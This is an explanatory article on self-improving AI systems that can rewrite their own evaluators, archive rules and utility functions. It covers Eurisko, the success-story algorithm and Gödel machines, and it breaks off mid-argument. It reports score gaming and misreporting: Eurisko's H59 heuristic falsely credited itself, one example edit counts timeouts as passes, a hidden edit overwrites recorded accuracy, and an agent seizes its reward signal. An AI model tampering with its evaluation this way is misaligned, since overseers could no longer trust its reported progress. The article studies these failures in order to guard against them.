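# AI systems that rewrite their own selection procedure, archive rules or fitness criteria

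## The parts of a self-improvement loop and who can change them

A self-improving AI system is a program that changes parts of itself, tests the changed version and keeps some of the changes. The mathematician I. J. Good described the possibility in 1966, and researchers built limited versions over the following decades, but progress was slow. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the older systems had to search for useful changes among low-level instructions or raw network weights. Large language models, which read and write ordinary program code, greatly narrowed that search, and by 2025 several research groups were running systems that rewrite their own code.

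Every self-improving system needs rules for deciding which changes to keep. Usually people write those rules and the system cannot change them. A few newer designs let the system change some of the rules too. Such a system can search for improvements in ways its designers never planned, but it can also, in principle, raise its score by changing how the score is calculated.

### What changes and what stays the same

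In this literature, an agent is a language model together with the program around it. Ren and colleagues write it as a pair, $(\theta, \Sigma)$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, and $\Sigma$ is the scaffold: the prompts, the memory, the tools the model can call, and the control logic that determines what happens and when. Other writers call the scaffold a harness, and "agent code" refers to the same thing.

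Most self-rewriting systems of the mid-2020s leave the model frozen and edit only the agent code. That still leaves plenty of room for improvement. For example, an edit might give a coding agent a tool that replaces one line of a file instead of rewriting the whole file, or make the agent attempt each task three times and submit the best attempt. Such edits are quicker to make than a new round of training and easier to undo. They also have to last beyond a single task, and Ren and colleagues do not count a note that an agent discards after one task as self-improvement.

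### One turn of the loop

Suppose the agents' job is to fix software bugs, and the developers have collected 100 bugs with a test for each. The outer loop is the cycle that repeats until the budget runs out:

1. A rule picks one of the stored agents. This agent is the parent.
2. The parent reads its own code, usually along with logs of its past failures, and writes an edit. The edited copy is the child.
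3. The loop runs the child on the 100 bugs, inside a sandbox that limits what it can touch.
4. A scoring program counts the passed tests and returns a number, say 0.43.
5. Another rule keeps the child or discards it, and the cycle starts again.

In step 2 the parent both solves problems and modifies agents. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls the part that solves the target problems the task agent and the part that modifies agents the meta agent. A coding system can use one program for both, because editing an agent is also a coding task. But if the target problem is reviewing scientific papers, skill at reviewing is weak evidence of skill at rewriting the reviewer.

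The selection rules are the parts of this cycle that determine which agents leave descendants. The *fitness criterion*, which some papers call utility, is the standard for what makes one agent better than another, here fixing more bugs. The *evaluator* is the procedure that applies this standard to an agent $a$ and returns a score $s(a)$, here between 0 and 1. It may be a test suite or another language model acting as a judge.

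The *acceptance gate*, written $V(a, a')$, compares a parent $a$ with its child $a'$ and returns 1 to accept the child or 0 to reject it. A strict gate returns 1 only when $s(a') > s(a)$. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same notation and distinguishes the gate's verdict from a true score $J(a)$, which may be impossible to compute. A gate has to finish and return an answer, but an agent's true ability depends on everything it might ever do, so $s(a)$ is a measurement of that ability and can be wrong.

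The *archive*, $A$, is the set of stored agents, and the *archive rule* decides which children enter it and which members stay. It can be much more lenient than a strict gate. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a loop, fixed by people, in which a child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even when it scores below its parent. Finally, *parent selection* gives each archived agent a probability of becoming the next parent. The simplest version is proportional to score:

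$$P(a) = \frac{s(a)}{\sum_{b \in A} s(b)}$$

Working systems often add a discount for agents that already have many children.

The gate and the archive rule, which in many systems are the same few lines of code, determine whether an agent is kept or discarded. Parent selection determines whether a kept agent has descendants. An agent can stay in the archive for the whole run without becoming a parent, and so have no effect on later agents. The evaluator doesn't discard or select agents itself, but a strict gate, a score-based archive rule and score-proportional parent selection all use its output, so one change to the evaluator can change the behavior of all three.

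### Three agents and three edits

An example archive holds three agents, X, Y and Z. X fixes 50 of the 100 bugs, Y fixes 40 and Z fixes 20, so their scores are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.20. Score-proportional selection divides each score by the total, 1.10, so the probability of being picked is about 0.45 for X, 0.36 for Y and 0.18 for Z. In each of the following cases, the system starts from this set-up and edits one rule.

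| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed, out of 100 | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Score under the original rules | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Chance of becoming the parent, original rules | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Chance with uniform parent selection | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Chance after the archive drops scores below 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.44 | dropped |
| Score when a timeout counts as a pass | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
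| Chance when a timeout counts as a pass | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.40 |

Changing parent selection from score-proportional to uniform gives each of the three agents a one-in-three chance of being chosen. Over thirty turns of the loop, Z would be the parent ten times on average, up from five or six. This may help if Z contains the beginnings of a useful tool, or it may waste a good part of the budget. X still fixes 50 bugs and scores 0.50 under either rule.

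Changing the archive rule to drop every agent that scores below 0.30 removes Z, which raises the chances of selecting X and Y as parents to 0.56 and 0.44. This edit is more drastic than the change to parent selection because nothing can branch from Z any more. If the best agent reachable from this archive was a great-grandchild of Z, the search will now miss it. The scores of X and Y don't change, and they still measure the same thing.

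Suppose next that Z ran out of time on 40 of the bugs it failed to fix, and that X and Y never ran out of time. The system edits the evaluator so that a timeout counts as a pass. Z now scores 0.60, the highest in the archive, although its code has not changed. It becomes the most likely parent, with probability 0.40, and an archive rule with a cutoff of 0.30 would no longer remove it. Its descendants can also raise their scores by timing out more often, and one that times out on every task scores 1.00.

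The edits to parent selection and the archive rule change where the loop searches and how long it keeps searching there, while the edit to the evaluator changes how results are scored. This affects how easily a mistake is noticed. If uniform selection was a bad idea, the scores will stall, and anyone who reads the log can see it. Counting timeouts as passes, however, will raise the scores even if it was a bad idea. When the best score goes from 0.50 one day to 0.60 the next, a reader of the log can't tell from the numbers alone that they measure different things.

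This distinction is not strict, because some edits that look like routine changes to the search also change what a score means. For example, the system might start running every agent five times and storing only the best run. If X has an even, independent chance of fixing each of the 100 bugs, its score varies by about 0.05 from run to run, and the best of five runs will average about 0.56 rather than 0.50. The test suite and X haven't changed, but luck now inflates the stored score, so using it as an ordinary score will lead to errors.

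### Revising an evaluator and tampering with one

*Evaluator tampering* is a change that raises the measured score by altering how the score is produced, recorded or used, without making the agent better at the task. The definition covers more than the scoring program because many parts of the system handle the score between a test run and a decision.

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, divide that route into five roles. Execution runs the agent; evaluation turns its output into a score; selection uses the score to accept, reject or promote; recording stores the results; and propagation carries records and code into later rounds. An edit can corrupt any of them. In their opening example, two lines hidden in an otherwise harmless change overwrite the accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it. This corrupts the recording, although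 the evaluator works correctly. Their term, harness tampering, is broader than evaluator tampering because it also covers edits that reach files outside the permitted boundary or attach a result to the wrong version of an agent, whether or not any score goes up.

Evaluators sometimes need changing, because test suites contain bugs and a benchmark that every agent passes no longer separates good agents from bad ones. An edit to the evaluator is therefore not necessarily tampering, even if scores rise afterwards.

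Whether the timeout edit is a correction or tampering depends on why the 40 runs timed out, which the changed line of code doesn't show. Suppose an engineer checks Z's 40 timeouts by hand and finds that every repair was correct and the test machine was just too slow to finish. Then Z actually fixes 60 bugs, the old score of 0.20 was wrong, and counting those timeouts as passes corrects it. (Rerunning the tests on a faster machine would be a better correction, since the next timeout may be a real failure.) If Z was instead stuck in a loop all 40 times, the same edit is tampering.

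Many real cases are easier than that. To get examples with known labels, Wang and colleagues had a language model write pairs of edits, one tampered and one benign, at the same place in the code and with the same apparent purpose. The tampered edit breaks an obligation, for instance that a stored value match the result it stands for, and the benign one doesn't. Because the text of the two edits differs, a careful reader who also has the surrounding files may be able to tell them apart. A hurried reviewer is likely to go by location and stated purpose, which don't distinguish them.

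A better test of a new evaluator is to check it against something it cannot influence. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that replaces its own evaluators during a run. The system tests each challenger on an *anchor*, a fixed set of examples with human labels or objective results, and the challenger takes over only if it does better on the anchor than the current evaluator. The system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, so that its record doesn't mix scores made to different standards.

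For the timeout edit, that would mean taking a sample of runs whose outcomes people have already checked and testing whether the new rule matches their judgments more often than the old one. If it does, the loop adopts the new rule and rescores X, Y and Z. This sample, the anchor, has to include timeouts, since without them it couldn't distinguish the two rules. The system must also be unable to edit the anchor, or it could change the standard used to judge its own rule changes.

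### The case for opening the rules and the case against

A system that can rewrite the rules that select it may gain real autonomy from human selection, or it may mainly gain a way to tamper with its own evaluation. Rules fixed by people limit what the system can become, but giving it control of the rules lets it satisfy them without improving.

*Hyperagents* argues that when people hand-write the part that does the improving, the system can improve only within the limits of that design. Adding another improver to improve the first does not help, because the new top level is also fixed, and so is any level added above it. Its solution is a system that can modify every part of itself, in principle including parent selection and evaluation. Iacob and colleagues add practical reasons for bringing the evaluator inside the loop. Some work, such as writing a scientific paper or a proof, has no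 direct benchmark. Where benchmarks exist, agents can saturate them or learn to exploit them, so leaving an evaluator unchanged does not keep it trustworthy.

The same weakness is also an argument for keeping the rules fixed. Moser and colleagues observe that once the part of a system that proposes changes can anticipate the gate, it can "optimize the gate" instead of pursuing the goal. This can happen even when nobody can edit the gate, because a fixed test may have gaps that a search may find. Write access makes it easier, because an agent that can edit the test does not need to find a gap. *Hyperagents* argues against fixed rules, but it kept the evaluator and the task data out of the agents' reach, citing safety, the prevention of evaluation gaming, and the need to compare runs. It also points out that every system built so far has a fixed boundary somewhere, if only in its hardware,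 execution environment and objective. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, allows any component to be revised, but only with a proof that the revision will raise expected reward.

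## Eurisko and the success-story algorithm

The question of which rules to leave open to editing is older than language models. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, ran a program called Eurisko, whose rules could rewrite one another and the records that determined how good each rule appeared. In the 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber and his colleagues at IDSIA, a research institute in Lugano, built learning systems that could change how they modified themselves, but not the test that determined which modifications were kept.

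### Rules stored as data

Lenat's previous program, AM, explored elementary mathematics with a fixed set of heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next. One was to use the same value for both inputs of a function, which turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. AM did well at first, but its heuristics suited the concepts it started with better than the ones it found later. Lenat conceived Eurisko in 1976 to search for new heuristics as well as new concepts.

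*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes how the program stores everything it works on, including its heuristics, as units. A unit is a record with named slots, each holding a value or a piece of code. At first each heuristic had only two slots that did anything, IF and THEN, and some of these ran to more than a page of code. Edits to them nearly always produced junk. Lenat then split them into many narrower slots, such as IfPotentiallyRelevant (a quick check of whether a rule might apply), IfTrulyRelevant (a slower, more careful check) and ThenConjecture (which proposes a conjecture). The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and edits began to yield rules that worked.

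Units also have a Worth, a number between 0 and 1000. Some have a separate MyWorth, because slots beginning with "My" describe the unit as a part of the program and the other slots describe whatever the unit represents. The unit for energy guns, from a task about designing fleets of spaceships, had a Worth of 100 because the guns were useless against heavy armor. Eurisko had lowered its MyWorth from 500 to 400 after spending time on unproductive analogies between energy guns and other weapons. When discussing heuristics, Lenat refers only to Worth, which was low for rules that seldom produced a useful result.

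Worth is one of several influences on what Eurisko does next. The program keeps agendas, which are lists of tasks, each with a numerical priority and reasons for doing it. In a log of a run that Lenat (1981) saved, one task has a priority of 825 and proposes finding examples of perfect squares, with a note to credit heuristic H7. After picking a task, the program collects the heuristics that might help and decides what order to run them in. Other things being equal, it prefers heuristics that have higher Worth, are more specific, or run faster.

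### Heuristics that edit heuristics

Lenat's heuristics in Eurisko can apply to other heuristics, without a separate class of rules for changing rules. For example, a heuristic for generalizing anything with a good record applies to both mathematical functions and other heuristics.

Eurisko, for instance, made a more general copy of a much-used rule called H12 by replacing an AND with an OR in the slot for the quick relevance check. The copy passed the quick check far more often than H12 but passed the careful one no more often, so the change gained nothing. Eurisko deleted the copy and wrote several new heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, one of which prohibited replacing AND with OR in this kind of slot. Most of them were bound to be too sweeping, so Eurisko followed each only some of the time and recorded how well it worked. It permanently kept the rule about AND and OR and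 a variant of one other.

In a companion paper, Lenat describes a heuristic, R26, that changed itself. R26 looks for a unit in which a normally dull slot holds something more interesting than a normally interesting slot of the same type. It then builds a new unit with the better value moved into the normally interesting slot. When Eurisko applied R26 to R26's own unit, the result was R26′, which first checks that there is plenty of computing time left. This was an improvement because R26 was slow and tended to set off a lot of further work. The Worth of R26′ rose while that of R26 fell, and Eurisko eventually archived R26.

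Successes of this kind were rare. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, Eurisko evaluated a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting. Of those 200, 11 were valuable new heuristics. Lenat had also stored the program's main control loop as units so that Eurisko could rewrite it, but he reports that those edits always led to bugs.

### The heuristic that took credit

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko synthesized, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited but at first could not see what made the rule so good. He monitored it and found that whenever the program made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name as one of the discoverers.

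In the terms Wang and colleagues use for harness tampering, H59 corrupted the recording by putting a false entry in Eurisko's record of who had discovered what. The conjectures themselves may have been good, and nothing in Lenat's account suggests a fault in how Eurisko rewarded discoverers.

This was hard to prevent because any safeguard would also have been code that the heuristics could edit. Lenat finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. His paper describes this fix in one sentence, without specifying what the protected code contained or how well the protection worked.

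Later accounts differ from Lenat's. In *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, Johnson (1984) writes that the heuristic searched for new concepts with the highest Worth and put its own name in their MyCreator slots. Eurisko did have such a slot, which recorded the person or heuristic that first made a unit, and Johnson had interviewed Lenat, so the detail may be right. But in his paper Lenat writes that the heuristic took credit for conjectures rather than concepts, and he doesn't name the slot. Johnson also leaves out the protected code, and this omission makes the episode sound like a curiosity that needed no repair. On the Alignment Forum's Eurisko page, Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg write that the heuristic named itself as the creator of other useful heuristics, which would cause the program to use it more often. A high Worth would probably lead to more frequent use, but Lenat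 reports false credit for conjectures.

For decades outsiders could not compare any of these versions with the program itself, because Lenat kept the code private. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes how the files turned up in a public archive of Stanford's old computer system after Lenat's death in 2023. Another enthusiast has since run Eurisko with almost no changes.

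Lenat describes a second bug that he thought even stranger. Eurisko produced a heuristic that rated all machine-made heuristics as terrible and directed the program to eliminate them. In effect this was a disastrous new archive rule, but by luck one of the first heuristics it eliminated was itself.

Lenat also took part in the selection. During the fleet-design work, he reviewed the results after about every 12 hours of machine time, removing heuristics he judged invalid and rewarding those he understood and liked. So although Eurisko could edit its own records, Lenat still influenced which rules it kept. H59 was discovered only because someone investigated a suspiciously good score.

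### Keeping a change only while it pays

Schmidhuber (2017) traces his work on self-modifying policies to a 1994 technical report. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes the method in detail, including the algorithm and several experiments.

Their learner has a single life, and its clock never resets. It occasionally receives rewards, and $R(t)$ is their total by time $t$. Its policy is a set of probabilities for choosing its next action. Some actions change the policy, and these take time like any others, so a learning method that takes too long lowers the reward per unit of time.

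Before each change the system copies the old probabilities onto a stack, a store in which the last item in is the first one out. Every so often the success-story algorithm runs a check. It ends the check by putting a tag on the stack with the current time and the reward so far, and any later changes go on top of that tag. If the tags still on the stack from earlier checks have times $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_V$, then at the end of a check at time $t$ the following holds:

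$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_2)}{t-t_2} < \dots < \frac{R(t)-R(t_V)}{t-t_V}$$

Each fraction is the average reward per unit of time since one of the tags, and the first is the average over the system's whole life. To survive, a change must have a higher average since its tag than the average since every earlier surviving tag. (Several changes may share a tag, in which case they stay or go together.)

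The algorithm enforces this from the top of the stack down. It compares the average rate of reward since the latest tag with the average since the tag before it. If the first average is higher, the check ends. Otherwise the algorithm removes everything above the latest tag from the stack, restores the old policy from the saved probabilities, removes the tag and compares the next pair. It can stop at the first pair that passes because the lower pairs passed earlier checks, and a higher rate of reward since then cannot make them fail.

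Suppose a system makes three changes, A, B and C, and runs a check every 100 time steps. It earns 10 points before A, then 20 in the interval after A, 40 after B and 10 after C.

| Time | Total reward | Average since latest change | Average since the tag before it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | none yet | none yet | Place a tag, then make change A |
| 200 | 30 | A: 0.20 | Start: 0.15 | Keep A, then make change B |
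| 300 | 70 | B: 0.40 | A: 0.30 | Keep B, then make change C |
| 400 | 80 | C: 0.10 | B: 0.25 | Undo C |
| 400, next pair | 80 | B: 0.25 | A: 0.23 | Keep B |

At time 400 the algorithm restores the policy that the system had just before C. The averages are now 0.20 since the start, 0.23 since A and 0.25 since B, so they satisfy the inequality again. C's poor results still lower B's average, because that average covers all the time since B. If the system had earned no points under C, the averages since A and since B would both have been 0.20. The inequality is strict, so the algorithm would have undone B as well, although B was the best change of the three.

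The algorithm can also keep a useless change if the tasks happen to get easier at the right moment, because a change gets credit for everything that follows it. Schmidhuber and colleagues accept this as a consequence of having one life to learn from, where the reward since a change is the only evidence of its long-term value. Every surviving change, including one that survived by luck, has to pass again at later checks.

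A maze experiment measured how much the undo step helped. The system searched for short programs that would take an agent to a series of goals. After each success, it raised the probabilities of the successful program's instructions. After the fifth goal, the policy favored the shortest solution for that goal so strongly that it was poorly suited to finding the sixth. As time passed without enough new reward, the algorithm undid some recent changes, and the search sped up. When the system carried its policy over from one set of goals to the next, it needed 873,000 steps for the whole experiment with the success-story algorithm and 1,820,000 without it, each at its best learning rate. At the end, 63 changes remained in force, compared with 996 without the algorithm.

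### A policy that edits its own editing

The maze experiment used a fixed learning procedure, but in a second design the policy also contains the learning procedure. The system runs programs in a simple machine language, and the policy gives the probability of each instruction at each position in the program. Most instructions do arithmetic or move data. One, IncProb, raises a chosen probability by 15 percent and rescales the others to fit, and nothing else can change the policy. The policy also determines how often IncProb runs and which probabilities it raises, so one use of IncProb can change how the system makes later changes.

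Another instruction, EndSelfMod, ends a series of changes and disables IncProb until a chosen number of further rewards has arrived, when the algorithm runs its check. This lets the policy delay its own evaluation, which is useful because some changes take a long time to pay off and nobody knows in advance how long. Waiting doesn't hide a poor result, because the average covers the whole delay. However, only nonzero rewards count toward the check, so a change that stops all reward also postpones the check that would undo it. Schmidhuber and colleagues don't let any instruction's probability fall below 0.001, which should allow the system to find a reward by chance eventually, though this could take a long time.

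They tried this design on increasingly hard functions, from $x+y$ up to $(x+y-z)^8$, with a reward for each answer within 0.0001 of the correct one. In this experiment the policy controlled when a series of changes ended, but they fixed the wait before the check at five rewards. After about 100 million trials the system computed the hardest function almost perfectly. By then it had made some 500,000 changes to its policy, of which about 200 were still in force.

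Random search would have needed around $10^{17}$ trials, but that comparison overstates the algorithm's contribution, because the gradual increase in difficulty also helped. As one would hope, the system used IncProb much more often soon after the start and less often near the end, when little was left to learn. But Schmidhuber and colleagues say it is difficult to tell how far the system was using self-modification to get better at self-modification.

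### What each system could reach

Before Lenat's repair, Eurisko's heuristics could edit one another, the control loop and the records on which their own Worth was based. Schmidhuber's policy could change its behavior, how it learned and, within limits, when it was next evaluated. None of its instructions could write to the clock, the reward total, the stack or the code that compared the averages.

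A rule like H59 would also have had nothing to falsify in the success-story algorithm, which keeps no list of discoverers and evaluates a change only by the reward that follows it. This is a crude way of assigning credit, as the near loss of B shows, but a rule cannot gain credit by adding its name to another rule's result. With a badly designed reward, a program could still have found a way to collect points without solving the task, and the algorithm would have kept the changes that led to it.

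Eurisko needed Lenat to go through its rules, and Schmidhuber and colleagues mention this reliance on human judgment when they compare his approach with theirs. People chose the tasks, instructions and reward for the Schmidhuber group's system, but it then used a fixed test to sort through half a million changes without anyone approving them one by one. In these two cases, at least, the system that could not change its own test needed less supervision.

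However, the test applies only after a change has taken effect. The example system lost 100 time steps to change C before the algorithm removed it, and some changes do harm that restoring an old policy cannot repair. Schmidhuber's later Gödel machine avoids the trial period by requiring proof that a change is worth making before it takes effect.

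## The Gödel machine: changes accepted only by proof

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a program that can rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that approves rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who constructed self-referential formal statements in 1931. Schmidhuber wanted to avoid the trial period of the success-story algorithm, because a learner with only one life might need all of it to evaluate a single way of behaving, while a proof about the outcome can take far less time.

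### The initial software

The machine has a single life of $T$ time steps, called cycles. People write its initial software, $p$, which has two parts that run side by side. One is a problem solver that deals with the outside world from the start, and it can be any existing learning algorithm. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for improvements to the whole of $p$. The standard of improvement is a utility function, $u$. In Schmidhuber's main example, $u$ is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

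$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=time}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the machine's internal state, $Env$ is the state of its environment, and $r(\tau)$ is the reward at cycle $\tau$. The symbol $E_\mu$ is an average over the ways the environment might respond. Designers can choose a different function, such as one based on the worst case, as long as they can state it formally.

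The initial software also contains axioms, the starting assumptions for the machine's proofs. They cover the hardware, the costs and rewards, the environment, the utility function, the initial software itself, and ordinary arithmetic and probability. A hardware axiom might specify that the pointer to the next instruction goes up by one each cycle unless the program jumps elsewhere. A reward axiom might specify that the total reward rises by 3 whenever a particular input arrives. The environment axioms can be partial descriptions, for instance giving only a set of probability distributions that includes the true one.

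The proof searcher systematically runs programs called proof techniques. A proof technique can read the machine's memory, but it can lengthen a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording something it has just read, so it cannot insert an invalid step. It can also produce a candidate rewrite, a program Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*.

### From a proof to a rewrite

The machine runs a switchprog only if a proof ends in a *target theorem*, which has this form:

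$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1)=1),\, Env(t_1)] \;>\; u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1)=0),\, Env(t_1)]$$

The switchbit is normally 0. The left side is the expected utility if the bit is 1 at a chosen time $t_1$, in which case the switchprog takes over. The right side is the expected utility if the bit is still 0, so $p$ keeps running and searching for other rewrites. The symbol $\oplus$ means that only this bit differs between the two cases.

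Suppose a machine lives for 1,000,000 cycles and earns one point for each task it completes. Its problem solver needs 80 cycles of computing per task, but the proof searcher takes up a fifth of the machine's time, so each task takes 100 cycles in all. One of the axioms is that the environment never pays out more than one point per 80 cycles, however fast the machine works. A rewrite could then go as follows:

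1. A proof technique writes a switchprog that erases the proof searcher and gives all the computing time to the problem solver. The erasing takes 80 cycles.
2. The technique calculates the utility of switching at cycle 200,000. That leaves 800,000 cycles, of which 80 go on erasing. The solver then completes a task every 80 cycles and earns 9,999 points.
3. It calculates the most that the machine could earn by carrying on instead. The searcher's timetable rules out any other rewrite for 10,000 cycles, in which the machine would earn 100 points. After that, even the best possible rewrite could earn only one point per 80 cycles, or 9,875 points, which makes 9,975 in total.
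4. Since 9,999 is more than 9,975, the proof ends in a target theorem.
5. An instruction called *check* confirms that the last line of the proof has the right form and that there is still time before cycle 200,000. It sets the switchbit to 1, waits for that cycle to pass and starts the switchprog.

The target theorem requires a comparison with a machine that keeps looking for something better. Such a machine is much harder to beat than one that never changes, which would earn 8,000 points.

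Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem follows from this comparison. It assumes that the utility function is formal and that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they don't lead to a contradiction. Any rewrite that the machine makes through a target theorem then has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative, because "waiting" already includes every alternative the searcher might find later. If one of them were worth waiting for, the machine could not have proved that it was better to switch now. In a relaxed version of the design, the target theorem uses $\geq$ instead of $>$, so the machine makes a change as soon as it can prove that the change won't lower utility.

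A rewrite is optimal only relative to the machine's utility function, axioms and initial proof searcher. A different searcher might have found a better rewrite much earlier. Axioms can also be consistent but false. If the environment in the example actually awarded a point every 50 cycles, the proof would still be valid, but the machine would have erased the component that might have found a faster solver.

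### Rewriting the rules of acceptance

The example machine erased its own acceptance gate, which the design permits. Schmidhuber expects this only in uninteresting environments, such as one where the best policy is to repeat one action forever. More often, he expects the machine to speed up parts of the proof searcher or change the order in which it generates proofs. The machine can also replace the problem solver, add theorems it has derived to its axioms, and change its utility function or the target theorem. It might spend 10 years of a 100-year life building faster hardware for itself. Its software cannot directly overwrite the parts of memory that the hardware reserves, such as the clock.

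Only the current *check* can set the switchbit or start a switchprog, and it requires a proof about the current $u$. A switchprog that replaces *check* or $u$ therefore needs the same kind of proof as any other.

Suppose the example machine considers a new utility function that awards a million points per cycle for doing nothing. The target theorem uses the old function on both sides, so the result depends on how many tasks the machine would complete after the switch. It would complete none, so the rewrite fails. But a new formula that always gave the same values as the old one and took less time to compute might well pass.

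Once a switchprog has replaced the gate, the new gate decides on later changes. The old standard still has an influence, because a proof of the switch's utility has to take into account all the later rewrites that the switch makes possible. Schmidhuber describes this as collapsing all the meta-levels into one. The design needs no separate improver to improve the improver, so it avoids the fixed top level that *Hyperagents* criticizes.

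False credit like H59's in Eurisko would be pointless in a Gödel machine, because it doesn't raise expected reward. However, the proof requirement does not rule out evaluator tampering, even if the machine leaves its utility function alone. When $u$ is a sum of external reward signals, a machine might be able to prove that taking over the device that sends them would bring in more reward. A rewrite that made it do so would satisfy the target theorem.

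### Judging the future by the current utility

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when an agent has a reason to change its own goals. At every step of their model, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the policy or utility function it will use next. They assume it can make any such change at any time, so an agent that keeps its goals does so by choice.

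One of their examples is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface, for which it receives rewards between 0 and 1. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it has a reason to do this depends on how it values the future:

- A *hedonistic* agent evaluates each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
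- An *ignorant* agent uses its current utility function, but predicts its future behavior as if changing itself had no effect on what it does.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its current utility function, and predicts what its changed self would actually do.

In symbols, the value $Q$ of an action is the utility of the present step plus the discounted value $V$ of what follows:

$$Q^{\text{he}} = E[u_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\text{he},\pi}] \qquad Q^{\text{ig}} = E[u_t + \gamma V_t^{\text{ig},\pi}] \qquad Q^{\text{re}} = E[u_t + \gamma V_t^{\text{re},\pi_{t+1}}]$$

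The hedonistic formula uses the next utility function, $u_{t+1}$, where the other two use the current one, $u_t$. The realistic formula uses the next policy, $\pi_{t+1}$, where the other two use the current one, $\pi$. The discount factor $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, so that 1 point per step forever adds up to 10. The chess agent currently earns 0.5 per step. If it adopts the constant function, it will have no reason to play well and will earn only 0.1 per step by the original standard, starting with the next move.

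| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of switching to the constant function | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Switch |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 | Keep |

By the original standard, the switch is worth 1.4, which consists of 0.5 for the present move, which is the same either way, and 0.9 for all later moves. The hedonistic agent expects 10 because it uses the new function to evaluate the results of adopting that function.

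Everitt and colleagues prove the general versions of these results. Always choosing the constant function is optimal for a hedonistic agent, since no policy can be worth more than $1/(1-\gamma)$. An ignorant agent may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code, and its designers don't have to add a penalty for self-modification.

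A Gödel machine evaluates changes in the realistic way, because the target theorem uses the current $u$ and accounts for what the new software would do. But the theorem about realistic agents doesn't apply to it directly, since a Gödel machine usually starts with a poor policy and improves it only where it finds a proof. The distinction between realistic and hedonistic agents also matters for systems that use tests. In the example with 100 bugs, a loop would choose as a hedonistic agent does if it let agent Z grade itself with an evaluator that counts timeouts as passes.

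An agent that keeps its utility function can still corrupt the information that goes into it. Everitt and colleagues note that their realistic chess agent might alter the chess program so that it sends high rewards when the agent isn't winning.

### Useful changes without proofs

A machine may be unable to find proofs for many useful changes. For example, a coding agent might fix more bugs if it had a tool for replacing a single line of a file. To prove this, the agent would need axioms about the bugs it will encounter and how its language model will use the tool, and nobody knows how to write such axioms in useful detail.

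The search for proofs can also take a very long time. Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives each proof technique a share of the time that depends on its probability, and in his example longer techniques are less probable. If a technique has probability $P$ and needs $f$ steps, the searcher may take on the order of $f/P$ steps to complete it. With ten possible instructions, a given 20-instruction technique has a probability of $10^{-20}$, so the search may take about $10^{20}$ times as long as the technique itself. Schmidhuber proves that his searcher has the best possible order of complexity, but that result ignores constant factors, including the $10^{20}$ here. He hopes that the machine will reduce these factors by rewriting its searcher, but it first has to find a proof that justifies the rewrite.

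Schmidhuber replies to such doubts that the machine only has to prove which option is better, not calculate the exact utility of either. It may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine will save more time than it takes to install the new version. The axioms can include probability theory, so uncertainty about the world does not rule out proofs. And if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, he argues, humans can't do much either.

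This last reply is weak. Engineers constantly adopt changes that they can't prove useful, because the changes did well in tests, and the success-story algorithm also kept good changes without proving anything about them. A Gödel machine could learn from tests too if its axioms specified how much a good result should raise a change's expected value. But then the people who wrote the axioms would have made the most important judgment in advance. In any case, Moser and colleagues prove that any automatic gate that never accepts a bad change must reject some good ones. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test that has a small, controlled chance of error.

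### Trusting a successor

The rewrite in the example was easy to justify partly because the new software no longer searched for proofs. To go on improving, a machine must keep a proof searcher and show that the searcher won't approve something harmful later. Schmidhuber argues that destructive changes are prevented because the first change must already be provably useful for all the changes that follow. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows why the machine may be unable to find such a proof.

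They analyze a simpler agent that has a safe fallback action. It takes a different action only if it has a proof, from a set of axioms $T$, that this action is at least as good as the fallback. The agent is considering whether to turn itself into a successor that works in the same way and uses the same axioms. Any person who trusted $T$ would probably argue like this:

1. The successor will either take its fallback action or take an action that $T$ proves to be at least as good.
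2. Anything that $T$ proves is true.
3. The successor's action will therefore be at least as good as its fallback, so if the new fallback is as good as the old one, the change is safe.

The agent can establish the first line by reading the successor's code. For the second, it has to prove from $T$ that, for the relevant statements $\varphi$,
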